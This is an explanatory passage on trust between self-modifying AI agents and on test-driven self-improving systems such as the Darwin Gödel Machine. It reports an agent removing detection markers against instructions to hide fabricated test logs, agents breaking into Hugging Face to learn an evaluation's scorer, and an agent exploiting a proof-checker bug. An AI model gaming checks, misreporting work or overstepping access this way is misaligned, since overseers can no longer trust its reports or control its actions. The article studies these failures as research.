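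Steunebrink was not too optimistic that someone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and wait for results. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program, and he thought people might have to teach, test and correct such systems much as they do children. According to Zhang and colleagues, people now build self-improving systems without the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests its changes on benchmarks instead.

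Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that a program that simulates its own code can be equivalent to a Gödel machine. To do so, they replace the program's way of judging changes with a check for proofs of the target theorem, and its way of proposing changes with Schmidhuber's proof search. The equivalence is therefore true largely by construction, and it doesn't make the proofs easier to find.

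In the interview, Muehlhauser pointed out that some of MIRI's research was about agents that build a successor instead of editing themselves while they run. Steunebrink regarded this as the more general case. He said that an agent that makes a mistake in its own code may disable itself, while one that builds a flawed but powerful successor may be unable to stop it.

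## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

If an agent may be unable to stop its successor, it has to decide before building the successor whether to trust it. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict version of this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 MIRI draft. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. They asked whether such an agent could approve a successor that follows the same rule. A design *tiles* if agents built on it keep approving successors of the same kind, the way a tile repeats across a floor.

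### Trust without prediction

An agent can't check in advance everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs a more general argument based on how the successor chooses. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

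They contrast a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Existing methods might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general would devise strategies that nobody had thought to check. Similarly, chess players facing a strong program can't predict its moves, but they can be confident that it will beat them because they know its goal and how well it searches.

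In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, what the agent knows about its successor is the rule it follows. Suppose a program controls the pumps of a water tank and must never let the tank overflow. It can build a faster program to take over. It doesn't know which pump settings the faster program will choose, because these depend on future measurements and on calculations too long for it to carry out. It would like to argue as follows:

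1. The successor will use a setting only if it has proved that the setting is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, every setting that the successor uses will be safe.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The second is a problem if the agent and its successor use the same formal system T, because the agent would have to prove in T that whatever T proves about safety is true.

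### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system can hardly ever do this. Let T be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic, let T ⊢ P mean that T proves P, and let □P be the arithmetical statement that T proves P. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box P\rightarrow P,\ \text{ then } T\vdash P$$

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. The proof of this result uses Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences to build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". It also relies on three facts about provability. First, if T proves a statement, it can also prove that it does. Second, T can prove that if it proves both A and "A implies B", it proves B. Third, T can prove that if it proves A, it also proves that it proves A.

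1. T proves that L implies (□L → P), by the construction of L. It can therefore prove that □L implies (□□L → □P).
2. T also proves that □L implies □□L. Combining this with step 1, it proves that □L implies □P.
3. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then it proves that □L implies P.
4. But "□L implies P" is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

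If P is the statement that 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove that 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

In the tank example, one setting runs every inflow pump at full power and floods the tank. If T could prove the argument's second step for every setting, it would prove that if T proves this setting safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the setting safe. Adding the second step as an axiom doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the enlarged system too. The program could then prove every setting safe, so its rule would allow all of them.

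### Trust that runs out

A system can still vouch for a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system add to the one before it the axiom that everything the earlier system proves is true:

$$T_{n+1}=T_n+\{\Box_n\varphi\rightarrow\varphi\ \text{ for every statement } \varphi\}$$

Here □ₙ means that Tₙ proves the statement. A program that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, and that successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the program uses T₀ and can approve only successors that use a weaker part of arithmetic. The *Löbian obstacle* is that each successor has to justify its actions in a weaker system than its parent did, even though it may be much faster.

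A designer can start with more levels. If a program rewrites itself a billion times per second, a trillion levels last about 17 minutes, but a hundred-digit number of levels is nearly as easy to write down and would outlast any computer. Every level also contains ordinary arithmetic, which is enough for most engineering. The obstacle is therefore less of a practical barrier than it first appears, but it does show that a parent cannot trust its successor for the natural reason that they reason in the same way.

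Mathematicians can extend the levels beyond all finite numbers. A program at the first infinite level can approve a successor at any finite level, so it can choose the length of the countdown after it has determined how many steps are required. But every descending sequence of these levels ends after finitely many steps.

### Chains that do not end

Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, nevertheless found an endless sequence of true theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. One way to build such a sequence is to tie the countdown to a contradiction in standard set theory, which presumably doesn't exist. If we number all the possible proofs in set theory, theory n consists of arithmetic and the axiom that, if set theory contains a contradiction and c is the number of the first proof of one, then a tower of c − n consistency statements is true. Each statement in the tower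 is the claim that arithmetic remains consistent when the statement below it is added.

If set theory is consistent, the axiom is trivially true. Theory n can't prove that set theory is consistent, so its proof that theory n + 1 is consistent has to cover both cases. If set theory is consistent, so is theory n + 1, because set theory can prove all the statements in such a tower. If set theory contains a contradiction, theory n can prove, by a check of the first n proofs one by one, that none of them reaches it, so c is greater than n. At least one level of the tower is then left, which is enough to show that theory n + 1 is consistent.

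The tank program only needs its theory to be consistent, as long as the program can simulate the tank. If a setting would make the tank overflow at some step, there is a proof of this in arithmetic, which consists of calculating what happens up to that step. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic therefore cannot also prove that the setting is safe.

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares calls Fallenstein's sequence one of MIRI's favoured partial solutions. It lets each agent trust its successor indefinitely down the line, but each theory is still weaker than the one before. The extra axiom is also unrelated to why a successor deserves trust.

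Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own proposal, *parametric polymorphism*, uses one theory for every generation. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and its special axiom is

$$\kappa>0\ \wedge\ \Box\,\varphi(\kappa)\ \rightarrow\ \varphi(\kappa-1)$$

Under the axiom, if the theory proves a statement about κ, that statement is true of κ − 1. The tank program can use this by restating its goal as avoiding an overflow for the next κ steps. Suppose it hands over control after one safe step, and its successor acts only if it can prove that the tank won't overflow in the κ steps after that. By the axiom, the tank is safe for at least κ − 1 of those steps, which makes κ with the first one. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The program can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory.

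Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the axiom leads from a proof about κ to a conclusion only about κ − 1. The axiom is also true for every whole number κ. It holds trivially when κ is 0, so everything the theory proves is true for 0. That makes the axiom true for 1, and the same argument then covers each larger number in turn. A proof that leaves κ unspecified therefore covers every number of steps, so the tank never overflows.

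The method has a drawback when a proof depends on κ being large. If the successor can prove a mathematical fact only for κ above 3, its parent can conclude that the fact holds only for κ above 4. The parent may then be unable to approve a successor that uses as much of this mathematics as the parent does. Soares lists declining mathematical strength as an unsatisfactory property of parametric polymorphism, and notes that restricting the agent's goal makes the method less limiting. The restatement used for the tank works because the goal is that something never happens.

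### The procrastination paradox

A different problem arises when a goal requires something to happen eventually. Suppose an agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, on any day. Each day, the agent may press the button or leave the task to its successor, provided it can prove that the button will get pressed. An agent that fully trusts its successor can reason that the successor will act only after proving that the button will get pressed, so the agent can do nothing today. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button.

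Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*. Hutter's agent also waited forever, always planning to press a button ten cycles later, but only because its horizon moved with it. Here the goal stays the same, and the fault is the agent's belief that some successor will act.

A theory can support this false belief without contradicting itself. Suppose the countdown starts at κ and the theory has infinitely many axioms, κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on. No ordinary number satisfies all of them, so mathematicians call a number that would do so *non-standard*. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and some ordinary number satisfies those. With such a theory, an agent never runs out of levels. It can prove that one of its successors will press the button by day κ, even though day κ never comes.

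Soares explains that a satisfactory solution must avoid both too little self-trust, which leads to the Löbian obstacle, and too much, which makes the system unsound. Fallenstein's sequence avoids too much self-trust because consistency alone does not justify waiting. A consistent theory cannot prove a false claim that the tank will never overflow, but it can prove a false claim that somebody will eventually press a button. An agent that uses a true theory can delegate pressing the button if it has a deadline. If the button must be pressed by day 10, the countdown ends that day and the last agent has to press it.

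### The obstacle in a Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares applied the obstacle to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Suppose the machine finds a way to double the speed of its proof searcher without changing anything else. It would then make later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage if they are improvements but a disadvantage if they are harmful. The machine can establish only that it will have proved each rewrite to be an improvement. To conclude from this that the rewrites are improvements, it would have to show that its own axioms prove only truths about utility, and by Löb's theorem it cannot do this in general.

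Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it concerns only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But the obstacle means such proofs may be missing where one would most expect them. Adding a faster subroutine to the solver is an easier case, because the machine may not have to judge whether its later rewrites are good if it can show that it would make the same ones at the same times with or without the subroutine.

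The machine's limited lifetime provides a better defence. A machine that runs for a million seconds at a billion steps per second has 10¹⁵ steps. Its designer could give it 10¹⁵ levels of axioms, all specified by a short description, and let it use one fewer level after every step. At any moment, the machine could then prove that all its later proofs will be true, since they will use only lower levels, and so it could approve the faster searcher. However, the designer has to build in this countdown from the start, and a machine with one fixed set of axioms doesn't have it.

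Fallenstein and Soares also studied a model with two parts: a *suggester* that proposes an action with a proof, and a *verifier* that checks the proof. A successor can have a much cleverer suggester while the verifier stays simple. According to Soares, their paper describes a toy scenario in which sound agents of this kind come to trust similar agents.

### Proof or evidence

One objection is that no practical agent will decide everything by formal proof. People trust colleagues who reason much as they do on the basis of experience, not theorems about each other's reasoning, and a machine could do the same with a successor. Soares and Fallenstein agree that practical agents will have to reason about successors under uncertainty, but give two reasons for starting with logic.

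The first is that people already use formal methods where failure would do great harm, as in autopilot software. An agent might use them for changes to itself, even if it handled everything else less strictly. The argument is stronger for agents that rewrite themselves many times. If every rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent, the risk is about 0.1% over a thousand rewrites and about 63% over a million. Testing can hardly show that the risk of each rewrite is low enough. But proofs don't settle the matter either, since a proof about the tank is only as reliable as its axioms about pumps and sensors.

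The second reason is that many of the logical obstacles reappear in early systems that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which seems to suggest otherwise. Both claims can be true because self-reference still rules out perfect knowledge of one's own probabilities but may allow nearly perfect knowledge.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how this could work in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They proved that a system can assign consistent probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, in such a way that

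$$a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\ \ \Rightarrow\ \ \mathbb{P}\bigl(a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\bigr)=1$$

If the probability the system assigns to a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Now take a sentence G that is true exactly when the system gives G a probability below 1/2. If G's probability were 0.4, the system would assign probability 1 to the statement that it is below 1/2, so G would have probability 1, not 0.4. If it were 0.6, the system would assign probability 0 to that statement, so G would have probability 0, not 0.6. The same argument rules out every value except 1/2. The system then assigns probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 1/2, but it can't assign probability 0 or 1 to the statement that G's probability is below 1/2.

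This tiny imprecision avoids the contradiction but not the procrastination paradox. Soares reports that the system turned out to be unsound, and that Fallenstein showed how an agent using it could put off a task forever. The system also requires more computation than any real machine could perform.

### Learning to trust one's own later beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues settled for beliefs that improve over time instead of exact self-knowledge. Their *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement it considers and revises these probabilities each day as it finds more proofs. The probabilities act as market prices, so a statement with probability 0.7 costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking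 only a limited amount. They proved that a computer can set such prices, though extremely slowly.

If the prices showed a lasting, easily computed pattern of error, some trader could exploit it forever. This also applies to errors about the program's own future prices. Suppose that today the program gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that its price for some statement will be above 0.9 next year. In the long run, it must give a probability of at least about 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the claim that the price will be above 0.9 and the statement is true. It therefore comes to expect that statements its later self prices highly will usually be true. The program also comes to give a high probability to the claim that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any computable number of steps, such as 2ⁿ steps on day n. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the program doesn't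 have to prove that its axioms are consistent.

This is the most convincing of these forms of self-trust, since it follows from a general test of good reasoning and needs no special axiom. But the theorem applies only in the long run and doesn't determine how long that is. It also concerns what the program will believe, while an agent that builds a successor has to trust what the successor will do. The theorem doesn't apply to a successor built in a different way.

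### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, approached the problem through an agent's decisions. They define trust as not wanting to interfere, so an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it when given the opportunity. The same definition could apply when a person considers relying on an AI, or when an AI considers letting a person change it. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

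Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend refusing, because paying then only loses money. An agent that follows either theory therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it gains nothing from the modification.

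Wei Dai, who invented UDT, described two versions of it. One of them, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once. Demski and colleagues show that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modifications, another policy without them produces the same behaviour and is therefore just as good. They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen its response to every situation doesn't need to trust its later self. Choosing every response in advance violates what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*, which requires that an agent's trust in its later self not depend on predicting exactly what that self will do.

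UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, without knowing its other responses, so it can coordinate them poorly. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It earns $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with a probability above 2/3, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, although pressing green both times would earn more.

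Demski and colleagues first ruled out such traps by assuming that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. UDT 1.0 then has no reason to modify itself. But they call this condition "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent's trust comes from assuming that its choices are good rather than from understanding how it makes them.

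Their main theorem replaces this with an argument about the agent's decision procedure. Suppose an agent will have to decide tomorrow whether to buy something, and today it could install a rule that forces it to buy. The argument has five steps:

1. Installing the rule is worth as much as only pretending to install it and then buying anyway, since the world reacts only to behaviour.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow.
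3. The agent expects to do at least as well if tomorrow's action is whichever one a search for the best combination selects, even though it doesn't know which action that is.
4. It is certain that its later self, choosing alone, would select the same action.
5. It knows that its later self will choose in this way.

The agent therefore expects some ordinary action today to do at least as well as installing the rule. It knows how its later self will decide but not what it will decide, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle.

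The third step is the weakest. Suppose the best combination is worth 6, but the agent expects only 5.8 from letting its later self choose, because that self might miscalculate. The agent would then prefer to force the purchase now. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent values its unknown later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best one. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, a problem that Christiano and colleagues tried to solve.

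*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error ε in the agent's estimate of its later choice. The error passes through the rest of the proof without growing. In the example, installing the rule can look better than the best ordinary action by at most 0.2. This apparent advantage disappears only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible self-modifications together as the agent learns.

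The theorem also applies only to simple self-modifications, each of which can change the response to a single observation and cannot force a further self-modification. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be made much weaker but not removed. If a change affects infinitely many of an agent's later responses, the agent never finishes seeing the consequences, so it can never judge whether the change was good.

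A more realistic theorem would combine UDT with logical induction, but this is difficult. UDT acts on the agent's prior, which here would be the logical inductor's first prices. Those prices can be almost anything, because the inductor has hardly begun to calculate, and an agent that relied on them could commit itself to a senseless policy.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of the coin game to explain what such an agent should do instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose it concludes from them that heads has a probability of 95%. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, being willing to pay loses $4.50 on average, so the agent should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should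 pay, just as it would with a fair coin. UDT therefore uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, so that a bad starting point matters less once it has had time to think.

Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to achieve this. In ordinary UDT, a policy assigns an action to each possible observation. An agent that changes its mind by thinking needs a policy that assigns an action to each possible state of its beliefs. But a statement listing all the agent's current probabilities is far longer than any statement to which the agent currently assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that assigns probabilities to these long statements as well. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further conditions on how the agent reasons,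 would be enough for a tiling theorem, though they expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".

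## What happens when self-changes are tested instead of proved?

Programmers today build self-improving systems without a tiling theorem. They let a program rewrite part of itself, run the new version on test tasks, and use the results to decide which versions to build on. Several of these systems are named after Schmidhuber's machine but drop the proof that he required in *Goedel Machines* before any rewrite.

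*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems that Schmidhuber co-wrote, divides a modern agent into a language model and a *scaffold*, the ordinary software that supplies the model with prompts, memory and tools. An agent can improve by retraining its model or by changing its scaffold, and changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo. A language model can propose changes that at least make sense, whereas earlier self-improving programs had to search among low-level instructions or raw network weights, where most random changes are useless.

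### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent, a short Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature, and the parent writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few children are most likely to be picked as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

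Only the scaffold can change. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed, whereas a Gödel machine could rewrite its own proof searcher.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot of shorter exercises in several programming languages. They also tested the finished agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

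| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench Verified | 14.2% | 28.9% |
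| SWE-bench Verified, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The rewrites were sensible engineering changes. One let the agent replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and another made it attempt a task several times and choose the best result. Such changes help with any model, which is probably why most of the gains carried over to other models.

In two comparisons, removing part of the design hindered progress. When the first agent wrote all the changes, instead of improved agents writing them, progress soon levelled off. When the system always built on its latest version and kept no archive, one bad rewrite made later improvements harder. The best agent's own ancestry includes two rewrites, in rounds 4 and 56, that lowered the score. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. A Gödel machine's target theorem compares whole futures, so the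 machine could have accepted them, but only with a proof that later gains would outweigh the losses.

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, all of which models often failed. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 82 tasks, or about a sixth of the benchmark. It also reports that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The first and best agents used the same model, so memorised solutions alone do not explain the rise from 20% to 50%. But where a test rejects correct solutions, a rewrite can raise the score by making the agent better at guessing what the test will accept.

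### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high score doesn't guarantee good descendants. Schmidhuber and his colleagues at KAUST, a Saudi university, therefore changed how the system picks parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge an agent by its *clade*, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

$$\text{estimate for agent } a=\frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests taken in the clade of } a}$$

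Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, and its two children pass 20 and 16. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 30 and 33. A has the higher individual score, 50% to 40%, but B's clade (B and its children) outscores A's by 48% to 37%, so the system is more likely to build on B. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which gives clades with few results a chance. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

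The clade estimate had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks with how productive an agent's line later became, compared with only 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that guided earlier systems. The best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the better of two rivals, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, solved 53.33%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 60 tasks, on which the lead would be only two tasks. The saving in computing time, a factor of 2.38, is more impressive. An agent from the search, with a stronger model, also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite.

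Wang and colleagues prove that a system could imitate a Gödel machine if it knew the true value of every clade, which is the expected performance of the best agent the clade will produce. They assume that only the final agent's performance counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each rewrite uses one unit of it. Schmidhuber's original machine has a single lifetime and must spend part of it on its own search, so these assumptions remove much of what made its decision hard. The theorem also doesn't cover the estimate the system actually uses, which averages past results and does not predict the best future result.

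### Rewriting the rewriter

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its test tasks and its self-rewriting both being programming, so an agent that improves at one should improve at the other. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at rewriting itself as a result.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both parts. The procedure that produces improvements can therefore improve too. The language model and the tests are still fixed, and the rule for choosing parents is also fixed in the main experiments.

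On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they were not tailored to programming. They did significantly better than earlier systems at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, including on tasks held out from the search. Versions without self-improvement or without an archive made little or no progress.

The meta agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance. Zhang and colleagues then used hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. This is better evidence of learning to improve than a rising score on one benchmark, because skill at reviewing papers could not explain it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their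 results do not show that the improvement accelerates or continues without limit.

### Luck and cheating

A Gödel machine's proof covers all the reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. A test covers only a sample of tasks, and a search that keeps the agent with the best result will partly select for luck. On Polyglot, for example, the best agent fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search to 30.7% on the full set. The first agent, which had not been selected for its score, stayed at about 14%, so the gain was about 16.5 percentage points, not the 24 measured on the 50 tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 30.7%, its score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so luck in choosing among dozens of agents could account for the whole drop.

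Cheating is a more serious problem than luck. Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes wrote out a record of running tests, with successful results, without having run any. They had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to fix this. Their software added special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checker looked for these markers in the model's own text, since finding them there meant that the model had fabricated a record. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as detecting and deleting fabricated records. Another got a perfect score after only two rewrites by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the checker could not detect the fabrications. The checker's code was hidden from these agents, and such cheating was more frequent when agents could see it.

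Proof would not have prevented this. If the checker's score had been a Gödel machine's utility, the machine could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement. Requiring a proof guards against mistakes about whether a rewrite raises utility, but not against a utility function that does not match what the designer wanted.

*From AGI to ASI* calls the lack of good enough, scalable tests the Evaluation Problem and considers it one of the most plausible obstacles to self-improvement. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The research organisation METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. They weren't rewriting themselves,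 but a self-improving system would put the same pressure on its tests in every round.

Even formal proof depends on the software that checks it. In a simulated mathematics conference run by Paglieri and colleagues, an agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some reported it to their peers and organised a boycott.

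### Errors over many accepted changes

Small losses can add up even when nobody cheats. Suppose a designer accepts any new version that keeps at least 98% of what its parent could do. After 35 rewrites, the system may retain as little as 0.98^35, or about 49%, of its original ability. To keep the total loss over 1,000 rewrites below 2%, each rewrite could lose only about 0.002%, far too little to detect with a test of a few hundred tasks.

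The designer can avoid this drift by measuring every version against the same standard instead of against its parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this by scoring each agent from scratch. But this protects only what the tests measure, so the risk of damaging a safeguard that no test covers still grows with every rewrite.

There is also the chance of accepting a bad version because it happened to pass. A statistical rule can limit this chance in advance. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, uses such a rule for a related decision, when a program that learns from a teacher can do without the teacher. The program may take up to eight tests, each with 252 fresh examples, and it drops the teacher only if it makes no error in one of them. A program that is wrong more than 2% of the time passes a given test with a probability of at most

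$$0.98^{252}\approx 0.006$$

so its chance of passing any of the eight is at most 5%.

The same arithmetic would work for accepting rewrites. To keep the total risk at 5% over a million tests, each test would need 833 examples, only about three times as many. But every test would need new examples, or 833 million in total, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly used the same small set of tasks.

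In Lu's experiments with simple logical rules, a less careful criterion dropped the teacher as soon as the program's predictions stopped changing. In one setting, this left an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials. The statistical rule never exceeded 2% error in that setting, but it needed about 1,033 labelled examples per trial instead of 27.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes a limited precaution of this kind when it picks its final agent. It compares pass rates that the agents probably exceed, rather than their average results. Suppose one agent has passed 9 of 10 tests and another 80 of 100. If all pass rates were equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% probability that the first agent's true rate is above 0.64, and the same probability that the second's is above 0.72, so the system would choose the second. This reduces the role of luck, but it does not bound the chance of a mistake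 over the whole search.

### What self-revision cannot add

Lu also asks whether a program that rewrites itself can solve problems that no fixed program could. It can't, because a program that changes its solver, its tests and its own method of making changes is still carrying out one long computation, and a fixed program could simulate every step, including the rewrites. If the process eventually answers some yes-or-no question correctly for every input, a fixed program with access to the same outside information can do so too. Self-revision therefore can't create a halting oracle, which would determine whether any given program eventually stops.

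This theorem does little to show how useful self-improvement can be, because it sets no limit on speed, accuracy or the rate of progress. In Lu's example, a program keeps adding answers to a table so that it can look them up later. It answers more and more questions quickly, and this improvement never has to stop, although a slower program could have answered them all from the start.

A restriction on information matters more in practice. If a person secretly chooses one of two goals, and nothing the program observes depends on the choice, the program can't discover the goal by thinking longer or rewriting itself, although it could learn it from one truthful message from the person.

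Similarly, a program can pass every test without having learned the right rule. Suppose it should answer 1 when exactly one of the last two binary digits of a number is 1, and 0 otherwise, but it has learned to report the third digit from the right. Both rules give 0, 1 and 1 for the numbers 3, 5 and 6, so the program passes those three tests but gets the number 1 wrong. If the designer knows that the program answers 1 exactly when some fixed selection of the last three digits contains an odd number of 1s, testing 1, 2 and 4 is enough to identify the rule it learned.

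Lu proves that no program can find a sufficient set of tests in every case, even for telling two programs apart. Suppose one program outputs 0 for every input, and the other outputs 1 for an input t if a certain computation finishes within t steps and 0 otherwise. A finite set of tests guaranteed to expose any difference would reveal whether the computation ever finishes, which no general procedure can determine. Some knowledge of the task's structure has to come from elsewhere, such as a designer or a proof.

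In another of Lu's experiments, a program revised the order in which it asked its teacher questions. At first, it accepted revisions that raised its score on a sample but brought no real improvement. After the kind of input changed, revision helped. While it was still learning, the program could guarantee correct answers on an average of 50% of inputs, compared with 9% for a program that never revised its order. But a simple standard method reached 53% in about a ninth of the running time.

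### Can improvement feed itself?

Hutter had discussed runaway self-improvement in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a whole society of simulated minds ran faster, outsiders would see it speed up, but its members would notice no difference in their own thinking. On the Legg–Hutter measure, intelligence has an upper limit because no agent scores higher than AIXI, but the theory sets no limit on the speed or number of machines.

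*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter and Legg co-wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, also treats universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence, but it gives more weight to the speed and number of systems. It argues that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than today's, would together be superintelligent or close to it, even if none was a genius on its own.

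*From AGI to ASI* describes three ways AI systems could improve their successors: writing better code and hardware designs, producing better training data, or specialising and using the resources this saves to support larger groups. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives do the first. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, growth can be faster than exponential. For example, if capability doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Solomonoff discussed this in 1985. *From AGI to ASI* treats such growth as a strong assumption, since growth in real systems normally slows long before that point, but nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI.

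Progress could slow because research gets harder. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* doubts that this would hold back automated researchers for long. It estimates that better hardware, more investment and better algorithms together increase the effective supply of computing about tenfold a year, which would be enough to run 18 times as many automated researchers after little more than a year.

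Experiments are harder to speed up than thinking. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experimental results, and that wait can't be shortened, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. The paper concludes that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, but it does not rule out continued acceleration.

AI systems already contribute to AI research. Lu mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that automatically tests code written by a language model and has improved algorithms and infrastructure used to train AI. These improvements save time and money, but they don't show that each round of improvement makes the next one easier. To find out, researchers would have to give an early and a later version of the system that makes the improvements the same starting point and budget, then compare the successors they produce.

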